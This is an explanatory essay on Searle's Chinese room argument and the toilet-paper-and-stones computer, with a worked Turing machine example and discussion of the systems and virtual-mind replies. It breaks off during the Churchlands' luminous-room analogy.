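# Searle's argument that programs cannot produce intentionality, and the computer made of toilet paper and stones

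## The claim Searle attacked

The Chinese room is an argument in the philosophy of mind that no computer program is enough by itself to give the thing running it thoughts about anything. The American philosopher John Searle built it around a story in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Late in the article he turned to odder cases, including a computer made of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described in 1976. Searle assumed that such a computer has no mental states, whatever program it runs, and he counted this against the view that a mind is a program.

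The eight-page article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a paper together with replies from other researchers. Harnad, who edited the journal, recalls in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that his associate editor, Zenon Pylyshyn, secured the paper in 1979, under a title that he, Pylyshyn and Searle have all since forgotten. Much of the dispute since then has been about what a few words mean.

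### What a thought is about

In a note, Searle defines intentionality as the feature of certain mental states by which they are about something or directed at it. His examples are beliefs, desires and intentions. He excludes free-floating anxiety and depression because they have no object. Intentionality therefore covers more than intending to act. The intention to buy bread is an intentional state, and so is the belief that the bakery has closed.

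The content of a mental state is what it represents, such as that it is raining. One person can believe that it is raining while another hopes so and a third doubts it, all with the same content. In Searle's view, what makes a belief the particular belief it is are its content and what he calls its conditions of satisfaction and its direction of fit. The belief that it is raining is satisfied if it is raining. Direction of fit is whether the mind or the world has to change when the two don't match. If the day is dry, someone who believes it is raining is mistaken and ought to change her mind, but someone who wants rain has made no mistake, and only a change in the weather will satisfy his desire.

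Intentionality is different from consciousness. Free-floating anxiety is conscious but not about anything, and a woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Searle did think the two were linked. In 1979 he wrote that he believed only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones, though he did not know how to demonstrate it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reads him as going further and equating genuine intentionality with conscious intentionality. His 1980 argument does not need that link, because it concerns whether a program can give a system states that are about anything, so a critic who sets consciousness aside still has to answer it.

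Sentences and road signs are about things too, but only because people with minds use or interpret them that way. Nobody doubts that computers have this derived intentionality. Searle also set aside everyday talk in which a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. He thought people describe tools in such metaphors because they extend their own purposes into them. He wanted to know whether a computer could understand a story in the literal sense in which he understood English. He understood French less well than English, and German less well still, but he wrote that his adding machine had zero understanding, not just a lower degree of it.

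### Programs, and what they leave out

A program, in the sense used here, is a set of rules for changing symbols, and the rules don't refer to what the symbols mean or what they are made of. For example, a program could have a single rule, which is to remove the cross between two rows of strokes and close the gap. It would turn `|| x |||` into `|||||`.

A child who can tell a stroke from a cross can follow this rule without knowing what it is for. The rule is formal, meaning it depends only on the shape and arrangement of the marks. The marks, considered only as shapes, and the rule for manipulating them make up the system's syntax. Its semantics is what the marks stand for. If *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, the rule adds, and the example means 2 + 3 = 5. If *n* strokes stand for 2 to the power *n*, the same rule multiplies, and the example means 4 × 8 = 32. Someone watching only the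 marks and the rule could not tell which calculation the owner had in mind.

Pebbles with a twig between them, or voltages in a circuit, would work as well as pencil marks. A physical system that runs a program is a realization of it; other authors say "implementation" or "instantiation". It is hard to say exactly what a heap of pebbles has to do to count as running a program. Searle is referring to this independence from both meaning and material when he writes, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, that programs have a "purely formal" definition, whereas minds have contents of their own.

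### Strong AI and its slogan

Searle distinguishes two views of computer models of the mind. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for stating and testing psychological hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", that it literally understands because of its program, and that the program also explains how human beings understand. Many people now use "strong AI" for machines that match human abilities in every area, but Searle's term is about whether the machine has a mind. A computer could outperform everyone at everything and still have no thoughts, and strong AI would then be false of it.

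The part of strong AI that concerns literal understanding is a sufficiency thesis, which holds that for some program, anything that runs it has intentional states by virtue of running it. Searle grants that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think. He also grants that digital computers can think, if a digital computer is anything that realizes a program, because people presumably realize many programs and people think. He denies only that anything thinks by virtue of running a program. Since a single suitable program would make the sufficiency thesis true, he has to rule out all of them, which is why he insists that his argument doesn't depend on the details of any particular program.

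The slogan of strong AI is "mind is to brain as program is to hardware", and philosophers had supplied a serious argument for it. In the late 1950s, a leading materialist view was that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, is a certain activity of nerve cells. Hilary Putnam challenged this view in a 1967 paper now known as "The Nature of Mental States". He argued that if pain is one physical and chemical state, then a mammal, a reptile and an octopus must all be in that state when they are in pain, and so must any creature on another planet that can suffer. A single octopus whose pain had a different chemistry would refute the theory. Putnam thought it more likely that such creatures share a kind of organization, in which each has a state that is caused by injury, affects the animal's other states, and leads it to avoid whatever hurt it.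 He took this model from computing. In 1960 he had already compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealized computer, which is defined by a table of rules and can be built from any suitable material.

Functionalism grew out of this. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, not its material. Multiple realizability is the possibility that physically different systems share one mental state, or one program. In "Special Sciences" (1974), Jerry Fodor applied the idea beyond psychology. He observed that a string of shell beads, a dollar bill and a signed cheque have nothing physical in common, yet economists can state laws about money. Psychologists might likewise find laws about belief and memory that hold across brains of quite different construction. Functionalism is attractive because, if it is true, a mind does not depend on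 one chemistry, and psychologists can start work without waiting for neurologists to finish.

Searle accepts that more than one material might support a mind. Martians might have intentionality with brains made of different stuff, he says, and whether they do is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He rejects the claim that what these materials would have to share is a program. Not all functionalists make that claim. A causal role can include what happens at the eyes and hands, which a purely formal program does not specify, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fodor favoured the reply that a computer needs a robot's connections with the world. Searle tends to conflate functionalism and strong AI, saying that in both only programs matter. His argument bears directly on strong AI and on functionalists who think the relevant causal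 roles are computational.

Searle found a definite statement of his target in the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. In 1976 they stated their physical symbol system hypothesis, that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine, made of any material, that contains symbol structures and processes that create, copy, alter and destroy them. Searle cites a 1979 lecture by Newell for the view that the operation of such a system is the essence of the mental. He also cites a 1963 paper in which, he reports, Newell and Simon claimed that computers have exactly the kind of cognition that humans have, a claim he liked for being straightforward.

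Searle attacks strong AI, a claim about the essence of the mental that is bolder than Newell and Simon's 1976 hypothesis. Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, slightly oversimplifies by treating the two as names for one working assumption of the field. The hypothesis concerns intelligent action, and by "sufficient" Newell and Simon meant that engineers could organize a large enough symbol system so that it acts intelligently. Searle could accept this, because he allows for the sake of argument that the program's answers are perfect. Newell and Simon's account of symbols also goes beyond shape and arrangement, because what a symbol designates depends on whether the system could affect an object or behave in ways that depend on the object.

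### The man in the room

Searle's example was a kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a human reader says no, although the story never mentions eating. Schank's program, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, prints the same answer using a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI, as Searle describes them, conclude that the machine understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. Searle adds that Schank may not be committed to either claim.

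Searle then imagines doing the program's job by hand. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he sees as meaningless squiggles. He is given a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with further rules that tell him which shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions. They call the English rules the program and the shapes he hands back answers. In time he becomes so quick at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those just as well, but in English he knows what the words mean.

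Searle finds it quite obvious that he understands no Chinese in the room, although he has the inputs, the outputs and any program one likes. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands no Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. Critics have challenged this inference from the start, most often by saying that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper, or that a camera and limbs would supply the missing meaning.

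### Where the toilet paper comes in

The article's abstract reduces it to two propositions. The first is that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, which Searle takes to be an empirical fact. The second is that running a program is never enough to produce it. From the first he infers that anything else capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. By "causal powers" he means whatever the brain's physical processes do that produces mental states. The Chinese room, which fills the opening pages, supports the second proposition. Six replies follow, each labeled with the university or universities where Searle had encountered it. The article then becomes a dialogue that begins with the question of whether a machine could think.

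In this dialogue, a few paragraphs after saying that computers have a syntax but no semantics, Searle returns to the slogan about programs and hardware and names three points at which it fails. First, the same program can have "all sorts of crazy realizations" without any intentionality. His examples are Weizenbaum's computer made of toilet paper and stones, and the Chinese story program running on water pipes, on wind machines, or in the head of someone who speaks only English. Second, a program is purely formal, but a belief is not. The belief that it is raining has no particular shape, since people can express it in any number of sentences in different languages. Third, mental states are a product of the brain's operation, whereas a program is not in that way a product of the computer.

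Searle gives Weizenbaum's machine a single sentence and refers to the second chapter of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* for its construction. The example could support a conclusion that the Chinese room cannot. The man in the room already has a mind, so his case can show at most that running the program adds no understanding of Chinese. That would be enough to refute the claim that the program suffices for understanding Chinese. Near the end of the article, however, Searle draws a stronger conclusion, that for any program, something could run it and "still not have any mental states". The man cannot be an example of this, because he has mental states. A roll of toilet paper with stones on it might be, provided that it can run any program a defender of strong AI names and really has no mental states while doing so.

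## A computer made of toilet paper and stones

Searle never explains how a roll of toilet paper could run a program. He took the machine from Weizenbaum, who was also a critic of AI. But Weizenbaum objected to people handing certain decisions over to computers, and he could have made that objection even if he had accepted strong AI.

### Weizenbaum's own argument

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was famous for ELIZA, a 1960s program that carried on typed conversations, most memorably as a psychotherapist. He did not claim that it thought. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes him looking back on his 1962 article about a program that played five-in-a-row. Weizenbaum said the idea was "to create the powerful illusion that the computer was intelligent", but that he had taken considerable trouble to explain that the machine wasn't thinking.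 He had described its strategy well enough for anybody to write the program, and he did the same with ELIZA.

Searle names ELIZA among the programs to which his argument applies, so he and Weizenbaum agreed about that program, but for different reasons. Weizenbaum's reason was that "there wasn't much behind the scenes", which leaves open whether a more complex program would think. Searle's argument is supposed to apply however complex the program is.

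They also agreed that what a computer is made of makes no difference to the program it runs. A year before his book came out, Weizenbaum (1975) wrote in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* that the electrons in a computer obey physical law, but that the physical events inside it have no significance for the game it plays out, just as it doesn't matter how tightly a chess player grips his bishop. He argued that someone who can make up the laws of a world, unconstrained by physics, has more absolute authority over it than any playwright or emperor ever had, and he expected that kind of power to corrupt. Searle took the same independence from physics as a reason to doubt that programs could produce minds.

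The toilet paper computer appears in Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. In the book, he quotes the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on policy makers who "did not judge; they calculated", and he worried that computers were encouraging everyone else to do the same. In a passage that Berry reproduces, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but insists that people ought not to give them such tasks. He wrote that a computer might even reach the correct decision in some cases, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing ...". He had already complained in 1972 that when a computer decides, no human is responsible for the decision any longer, and nobody has a basis for challenging it.

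RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of Weizenbaum's book, says the book aims to show that there are activities computers ought not to engage in and research that nobody ought to do. The University of St Andrews lecture slides *Computer Power and Human Reason* state that Weizenbaum does not attack the possibility of AI. He objects to the "imperialism of instrumental reason", roughly the habit of treating every question as one about means. In one of his examples, retold in the slides, some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead, and ended up advising on how to do something terrible rather than whether to do it.

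Searle needed only the machine from Weizenbaum, and neither man's conclusion supports the other's. If strong AI were true and a suitably programmed computer understood every word of a trial, Weizenbaum would still object to letting it pass sentence. He wrote, in a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*, that however much intelligence computers attain, it must always be "an intelligence alien to genuine human problems and concerns". If Searle is right and the computer understands nothing, a court might still use it if its results were reliable enough, just as courts use breath tests.

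### Eight rules and two stones

The general plan of such a machine dates from 1936, when Turing set out to define exactly what a person can calculate by following fixed instructions. A "computer" was then a person, usually a woman, as *A Business Card Universal Turing Machine* points out, and Turing was describing her work with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* credits the name "Turing machine" to the logician Alonzo Church, who used it in a 1937 review.

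A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol from a short list. At any moment the machine is at one square and on one numbered rule. It looks up the rule and the square's symbol in a table, changes the symbol or moves one square along as the table specifies, and then goes to the next rule given there. If the table has no entry for that rule and symbol, the machine stops.

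Toilet paper already comes in sheets, so it makes a good tape, and two symbols are enough, a stone on the sheet or no stone. The example here is not Weizenbaum's own but a machine of the same kind. Rheingold (1985), in *Tools For Thought*, a history of computing, printed a table of eight instructions for a tape of Xs and Os. With a stone for every X and a bare sheet for every O, the table becomes this:

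| Rule | If there is a stone on the sheet | If the sheet is bare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick it up; go to rule 2 | Stop |
| 2 | Stop | Move right; go to rule 3 |
| 3 | Move right; stay on rule 3 | Move right; go to rule 4 |
| 4 | Move right; stay on rule 4 | Put down a stone; go to rule 5 |
| 5 | Move right; stay on rule 5 | Put down a stone; go to rule 6 |
| 6 | Move left; stay on rule 6 | Move left; go to rule 7 |
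| 7 | Move left; go to rule 8 | Stop |
| 8 | Move left; stay on rule 8 | Move right; go to rule 1 |

In this example, a woman unrolls some toilet paper on the floor, puts stones on two neighboring sheets and leaves the rest bare. She keeps one finger on the current sheet and another on the current rule. She starts at the left-hand stone, on rule 1. In the record of her work below, ● is a stone, · is a bare sheet, and brackets mark the current sheet.

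| Moves made so far | Rule she is on | The roll |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | [●] ● · · · · · |
| 1 | 2 | [·] ● · · · · · |
| 4 | 4 | · ● · [·] · · · |
| 5 | 5 | · ● · [●] · · · |
| 7 | 6 | · ● · ● [●] · · |
| 10 | 7 | · [●] · ● ● · · |
| 12 | 1 | · [●] · ● ● · · |
| 13 | 2 | · [·] · ● ● · · |
| 17 | 4 | · · · ● ● [·] · |
| 18 | 5 | · · · ● ● [●] · |
| 20 | 6 | · · · ● ● ● [●] |
| 25 | 7 | · [·] · ● ● ● ● |

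She first picks up the left-hand stone. She then walks right, past the other original stone and over one bare sheet, which will separate the old stones from the new ones. She puts down two stones beyond it and walks back. At move 10 she is on rule 7, which checks whether any of the original stones are left. There is one, so she follows rules 7 and 8 to the left end of what remains, and at move 12 she is back on rule 1. The second round goes the same way, except that she has to walk past the two new stones before adding two more. When she reaches rule 7 again, the sheet is bare. The table gives her nothing more to do, so she stops with four stones on the roll.

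That took 25 moves. Rheingold calls it twenty-six steps, which is the number of configurations, counting the one she started from.

The same table works for any number of stones lying side by side on an otherwise bare roll. Starting with *n* stones, she needs 3*n*² + 7*n* − 1 moves. Five stones become ten after 109 moves, and a hundred become two hundred after 30,699. The number of moves grows roughly with the square of *n* because she makes one round for each original stone and has to walk farther in each round when there are more stones.

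The woman has to tell a stone from a bare sheet, tell left from right, and find her place in the table. She does not have to know that she is doubling a number, and she would make the same 25 moves if she thought she was playing a solitary board game. Like the earlier rule for removing a cross from between two rows of strokes, the table also has a second reading. If *n* stones stand for 2 to the power *n*, she has squared 4 and got 16. Doing sums with stones is much older than Turing. The University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*, a guide to reading on the subject, traces the word "calculate" to the Latin for a small stone.

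### One table for every program

Answering questions about the burned hamburger story is much more complicated than doubling a number. A programmer could write a new table for each task, but the table for a story-understanding program would be enormous. Turing proved that one fixed table can do the work of any other, provided that someone first writes the other table on the tape. A machine with such a table is a universal Turing machine.

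A table can go on the roll as rows of stones. In the doubling program, Rheingold abbreviates the instruction for a stone under rule 7 as 7XL8, which means that on rule 7, if there is an X, she goes left and then to rule 8. Each of the four characters can become a row of stones followed by a bare sheet. Seven stones stand for 7 and eight for 8. For what she finds on the sheet, one stone means "a stone" and two mean "bare". For what she does, one stone means "put down a stone", two "pick it up", three "move left" and four "move right". 7XL8 then becomes rows of seven, one, three and eight stones. The doubling table has thirteen such entries, not counting the places where it says to stop. In this code, with two bare sheets between entries, the whole program takes up 246 sheets of toilet paper.

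The woman now has a different printed table, the universal one, and everything else is on the roll: the doubling program in code, the two stones she is to double, a mark showing which sheet she has reached in the part holding those stones, and a row of stones recording the number of the current doubling rule. Following the universal table, she repeats one routine. She checks whether the marked sheet has a stone on it. Then she goes to the coded program and, comparing rows stone by stone, looks for the entry that begins with the current rule number and what she just found. If no entry matches, she stops. Otherwise, she walks back, does what the entry prescribes, and replaces the recorded rule number with the one at the end of the entry.

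None of these jobs is much harder than doubling. She walks to a mark, compares two rows of stones, or copies a row from one place to another, and each job needs only a small table of its own. To keep her place, she needs more kinds of mark than a stone and a bare sheet, but she can treat a group of sheets as one mark. Three sheets in a row, each with or without a stone, give her eight different marks.

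Eight symbols are plenty. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky designed a universal machine that uses eight symbols and only 23 rules, according to the Queen's University lecture notes *Universal Turing Machine (Minsky's version)*. Its table therefore has at most 184 entries. Running it on toilet paper would take more rules, for reading the sheets three at a time, but the table would still be short enough for a patient person to use. The universal machine in *A Business Card Universal Turing Machine* is small enough to work by hand with a card. The user looks at one square through a hole in the card, and the card's orientation determines which rules apply. One rule is to replace a 5 with a 2 and move one square to the right.

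The list of basic actions can be just as short. The University at Buffalo's guide quotes a 1957 paper in which the logician Hao Wang describes a machine that can solve every solvable computation problem with four types of instruction. Two move the machine one square left or right, the third marks a blank square, and the fourth determines the next instruction based on what is in the square. The machine never needs to erase a mark, so a person using toilet paper and stones could run any program without removing a stone, although she would use more paper.

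The woman may need a great deal of toilet paper. Turing's proof assumes that the tape never runs out, so she must always be able to attach another roll. An ordinary computer has a fixed amount of memory and can only run programs that fit in it, so the roll is more powerful in this respect. There are also problems that no program can solve, such as telling in advance, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the roll can't solve them either. That limit doesn't help a defender of strong AI, who needs a mind to come from a program, because the woman can use her stones to do anything a program can do.

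She could run Schank's story program. It ran on a digital computer, which works by repeating a few basic operations on numbers in memory, such as adding two of them or copying one to another place. Each operation has a Turing machine table, as doubling does, so a programmer could translate the whole program into entries on the roll. The story and the question also go on the roll in code. Sixteen sheets, each with or without a stone, have 65,536 possible patterns, more than enough to give every Chinese character in ordinary use its own pattern. When she stops, someone who has the code can read the answer off the roll.

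The translation of Schank's program needs only Turing's theorem about the universal machine and the fact that an ordinary computer's basic operations have Turing machine tables. It does not require the Church–Turing thesis, which people often bring up at this point. Searle (2002) states the thesis as the claim that for any algorithm, some Turing machine can implement it. It is usually treated as a thesis rather than a theorem because "algorithm" is an informal notion.

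Searle also uses the thesis and the theorem to explain the appeal of cognitivism, his name for the view that the brain is a digital computer. If human intelligence is a matter of following algorithms, then some Turing machine can carry them out, and a universal machine can simulate that Turing machine. People who find this exciting usually picture an electronic machine, but the mathematics is the same for the woman with her stones. Anyone who uses universality to argue that a computer could have a mind therefore has to address her case too.

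The woman would follow the same formal principles as Schank's computer, as well as give the same answers. In 1980 Searle warned readers not to take his point to be that two machines can give the same answers while "operating on different formal principles". A supporter of strong AI could accept that and say that only the machine with the right principles understands. By following the universal table, the woman would carry out every step of the program in the right order, though each step would take her a great many moves and a long story could take longer than her lifetime. Searle could therefore say that his argument applied to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena", without waiting to see which programs AI researchers would write.

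The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Turing's "paper machine", a computer that consists of a human being following a program, among the forerunners of the Chinese room. The man in the room has to understand quite a lot, because his rules are in English and may run to thousands of pages. The woman's table is short and fixed, and following it takes so little understanding that a mechanical arm with a sensor for stones could replace her. The machine would then contain no mind, unless running the program is itself enough to produce one.

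## Whether the paper-and-stones machine understands nothing

Searle thinks it obvious that a computer made of toilet paper and stones would understand nothing when it ran the Chinese story program. His only stated reason is that paper and stones are "the wrong kind of stuff", since only something with the brain's causal powers can have intentionality. A supporter of strong AI will answer that the stones get whatever powers matter by running the right program. Searle can rule that out only if he already knows that no program is enough, which the example was meant to help show. So the example depends on readers sharing his reaction to it.

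Most readers probably share Searle's reaction that the machine understands nothing. But this reaction is weaker evidence than he has in the Chinese room, where the man can say whether he understands Chinese. If a mechanical arm moves the stones, there is nobody to ask. People conclude that the machine understands nothing because they can't see how paper and stones could understand anything.

### Mills, stadiums and telephones

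People had reacted to imaginary machines in this way for more than 250 years before Searle's article. In his *Monadology*, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) described a machine that could think, feel and perceive, and asked the reader to imagine it enlarged until a visitor could walk in as if into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another" and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz used the example to argue against the idea that matter in motion can produce a mind, and concluded that perception belongs to a simple substance, not to a machine.

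A visitor to a brain the size of a mill would see at most squirts of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that nerve cells use to signal each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nothing there would explain conscious experience. If failing to find understanding among the parts proved that there was none, brains wouldn't understand anything either. Searle can't accept that conclusion, because he counts the brain as a machine that thinks.

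The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, under the name A. Dneprov, argued against thinking machines in his 1961 story "The Game". In the story, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours each of them takes binary numbers from a neighbor, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character says this proves that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking itself, which he calls "a higher form of motion of living matter". The students' ignorance of Portuguese is good evidence that none of them understood the sentence, but his conclusion about the stadium as a whole depends on his view that only living matter thinks.

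Lawrence Davis and Ned Block challenged functionalism with examples in the 1970s. In a 1974 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Davis imagined a giant robot that satisfied a functionalist theory of pain, with telephone lines and offices full of staff in place of nerves. If the theory is true, the robot is in pain whenever the staff do their jobs correctly. Block's 1978 example uses the population of China. When a citizen's phone rings, they call the numbers on a list, without needing to speak. The lists reproduce the pattern in which the neurons of someone in pain activate each other. Block doubted that the population could collectively be in pain when no citizen felt any.

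Pain makes the reaction especially strong, and Searle later chose a similar case. In The New York Review of Books in 1982, he imagined a program that simulates thirst, running on millions of old beer cans with levers and windmills. At the end, a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Hardly anyone will think the cans feel thirsty, but someone can be sure they don't and still wonder whether such a machine could have a belief. Block seems to have treated the two questions separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the first to argue, against Searle, that the whole room might understand Chinese.

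### The woman, the table and the roll

According to what Searle calls the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the system as a whole understands. With the toilet paper roll, the system is the woman, her table, the paper and the stones. She does the work of a computer's processor, the part that carries out instructions, and a supporter of strong AI need not claim that the processor understands stories. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) recalls that when he asked one defender of the reply whether he meant that the room understands Chinese, the defender said yes.

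In 1980 Searle wrote that he could hardly imagine anyone who was not "in the grip of an ideology" finding it plausible that the man and his bits of paper together understand Chinese. He also argued against the idea by supposing that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols and does every step in his head, so that he can even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

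That last step doesn't follow, because something inside a person can do what the person can't. A 2002 paper by Jack Copeland, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of the catcher's brain solve equations that most cricketers couldn't solve on paper.

The universal machine gives an example that needs no brain science. When the woman doubles two stones by following the universal table, she runs two programs at once. The coded doubling program may be on rule 7 while she is on some other rule of the universal table, comparing two rows of stones. Suppose she memorized the table and the whole roll and did everything in her head. She would always know which universal rule she was on, but she might not know she was doubling anything. Both programs would run in the same head, and what is true of one would not have to be true of the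 other. So asking the woman can't settle whether a story program on the roll would understand stories, though the example doesn't show that it would.

David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, notes that Searle tells us little about the conversation. If the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or what he ate. Cole also imagines a program that answers questions in Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and denies in each that it knows the other. He argues that if there is any understanding, the evidence suggests two minds, neither of which is the operator's.

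In 1980 Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested that a running program might create a mind distinct from the person or machine that runs it. Philosophers now call this the virtual mind reply. Tim Maudlin took up the idea in 1989 while discussing a computer made of water buckets. He wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

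Searle considered the possibility that one man could contain two subsystems, and thought they would be nothing alike. In his account, the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this second claim describes what the man knows about the symbols. Searle needed to say what the Chinese subsystem knows, and he gave no way of finding out except by asking the man again.

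The physicist Roger Penrose defends Searle by expanding the room to the size of India and having the inhabitants do the processing. He finds it very implausible that this creates a disembodied understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the people carrying out the steps. Cole had already answered this kind of appeal in 1984, when he imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew exactly what it was doing. He argued that the neurons would mistakenly find it implausible that they produced someone who understands English by squirting chemicals at each other.

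Searle's better complaint is that the systems reply begs the question. Its defenders say that the system understands because it has a program and gives the right answers, but Searle had just denied that these are enough. Cole's examples don't help them here, since they show only whose understanding it would be if there were any. Still, the defenders have less to prove than Searle suggests. He infers the system's ignorance from the man's, and they only have to show that this inference fails. He can't even make the inference when a mechanical arm moves the stones, because there is no man in the system.

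### Stomachs and thermostats

Searle also thought that the systems reply would attribute minds to far too many things. At some level of description, he wrote, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. If inputs and outputs with a program in between are enough to make a subsystem understand, he saw no principled way to deny that the stomach, the heart and the liver understand too. He didn't think defenders of the reply could avoid this by saying that a stomach takes in food whereas the room takes in information, because the Chinese symbols aren't information to the man inside either. Outsiders interpret the symbols as information, and they could interpret food the same way.

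This objection doesn't refute the sufficiency thesis, which doesn't imply that every program is enough for a mind. A toilet-paper roll that doubles the number of stones on it runs a program, and a supporter of strong AI can agree that it understands nothing. A stomach would be a problem for the thesis only if it ran a program that can answer questions about the burned hamburger. Perhaps it does, if people may describe a stomach as running any program they like. But that is a problem about what counts as running a program, and it would arise even without the systems reply.

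Searle had an easier target in the 1979 claim by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle told his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a hunk of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, the kind that can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If McCarthy were right, Searle added, strong AI could never explain what distinguishes minds from everything else, because minds would be everywhere.

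A supporter of strong AI can disagree with McCarthy. Searle acknowledges that he is asserting without argument that thermostats have no beliefs and that any theory implying otherwise is false. Few people will object to that about a thermostat, but the toilet-paper computer is a harder case because it can run a program of any complexity. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* criticizes the argument as full of unexplained terms, such as "converse", although the post relies on Wikipedia for Searle's wording. Searle answered complaints of this sort by saying that he needed only clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence. His adding machine is a clear case of absence, but a toilet-paper computer that can discuss a story as well as a native speaker is not, at least for the people he was arguing with.

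### Thirty-two million years

Nobody has seen such a roll, and any mental picture of one is bound to be wrong about its size and speed. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar complaint when they reprinted Searle's article in their collection *The Mind's I*. They said he had casually described the rest of the system as "a few slips of paper", and that his image had "blinded him to the realities of the situation".

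Searle replied furiously in The New York Review of Books that he had never written those words, and that Hofstadter and Dennett had repeated the invented quotation five times. He was right about the wording, but he did write of "bits of paper" when he mocked the systems reply, even though he also gave the man a large ledger and banks of data in the same article.

The size of the system is easy to estimate. The table below assumes that the woman takes one step every second and never rests.

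| Task | Steps | Time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling a row of 100 stones | 30,699 stone moves | 8.5 hours |
| Producing one word-piece with a language model of 10¹¹ parameters | 2 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations | about 6,300 years |
| Working out one signal at each of a brain's 10¹⁴ connections | 10¹⁵ stone moves | about 32 million years |

A language model is a program that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time. Its parameters are stored numbers, and for each word-piece it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with 10¹¹ parameters therefore does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per word-piece, which would take about 6,300 years at one operation per second. A reply of a hundred word-pieces would take 630,000 years, not counting the time needed to read the question. The woman would take far longer with the roll and stones, because a single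 multiplication would require a great many stone moves.

The figure of 10¹⁴ for the brain comes from 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each. The table assumes that working out one signal at one connection takes ten stone moves, which is far too few, and the total is still 10¹⁵ moves. Someone who watched the woman for five hours would see less than one part in 50 billion of the work needed for a single signal at each connection. It would be no surprise if they saw no understanding in that time, whether or not the machine was going to understand anything.

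Searle said that the only answer to the memorizing man he could find in Hofstadter and Dennett was that no normal human being could remember so much. He wrote that this was true but irrelevant, because syntax alone doesn't give you semantics. He thought speed was irrelevant too, since someone who thinks slowly is still thinking.

Searle is right that the sufficiency thesis applies to slow machines too. Anyone who says that the roll fails to understand because it is too slow has given up the thesis, unless the timing of the steps is part of the program. But size and speed affect how far anyone should trust the intuition that the machine understands nothing. Searle doesn't need the toilet paper if he already knows that syntax is not enough for semantics, but if he wants it to help convince other people, he can't call it irrelevant that they are picturing a machine of the wrong size and speed.

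### Waving a magnet in the dark

Scientists have had to overrule reactions like this before. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) mention George Berkeley, who found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could be sound, and Blake and Goethe, who couldn't conceive that small particles might be enough for light. The Churchlands then invent a case to match Searle's.

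In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic had replied by describing a man who waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up, but it stays pitch-black. The critic concludes that moving forces around, in whatever way, is not enough to make light.

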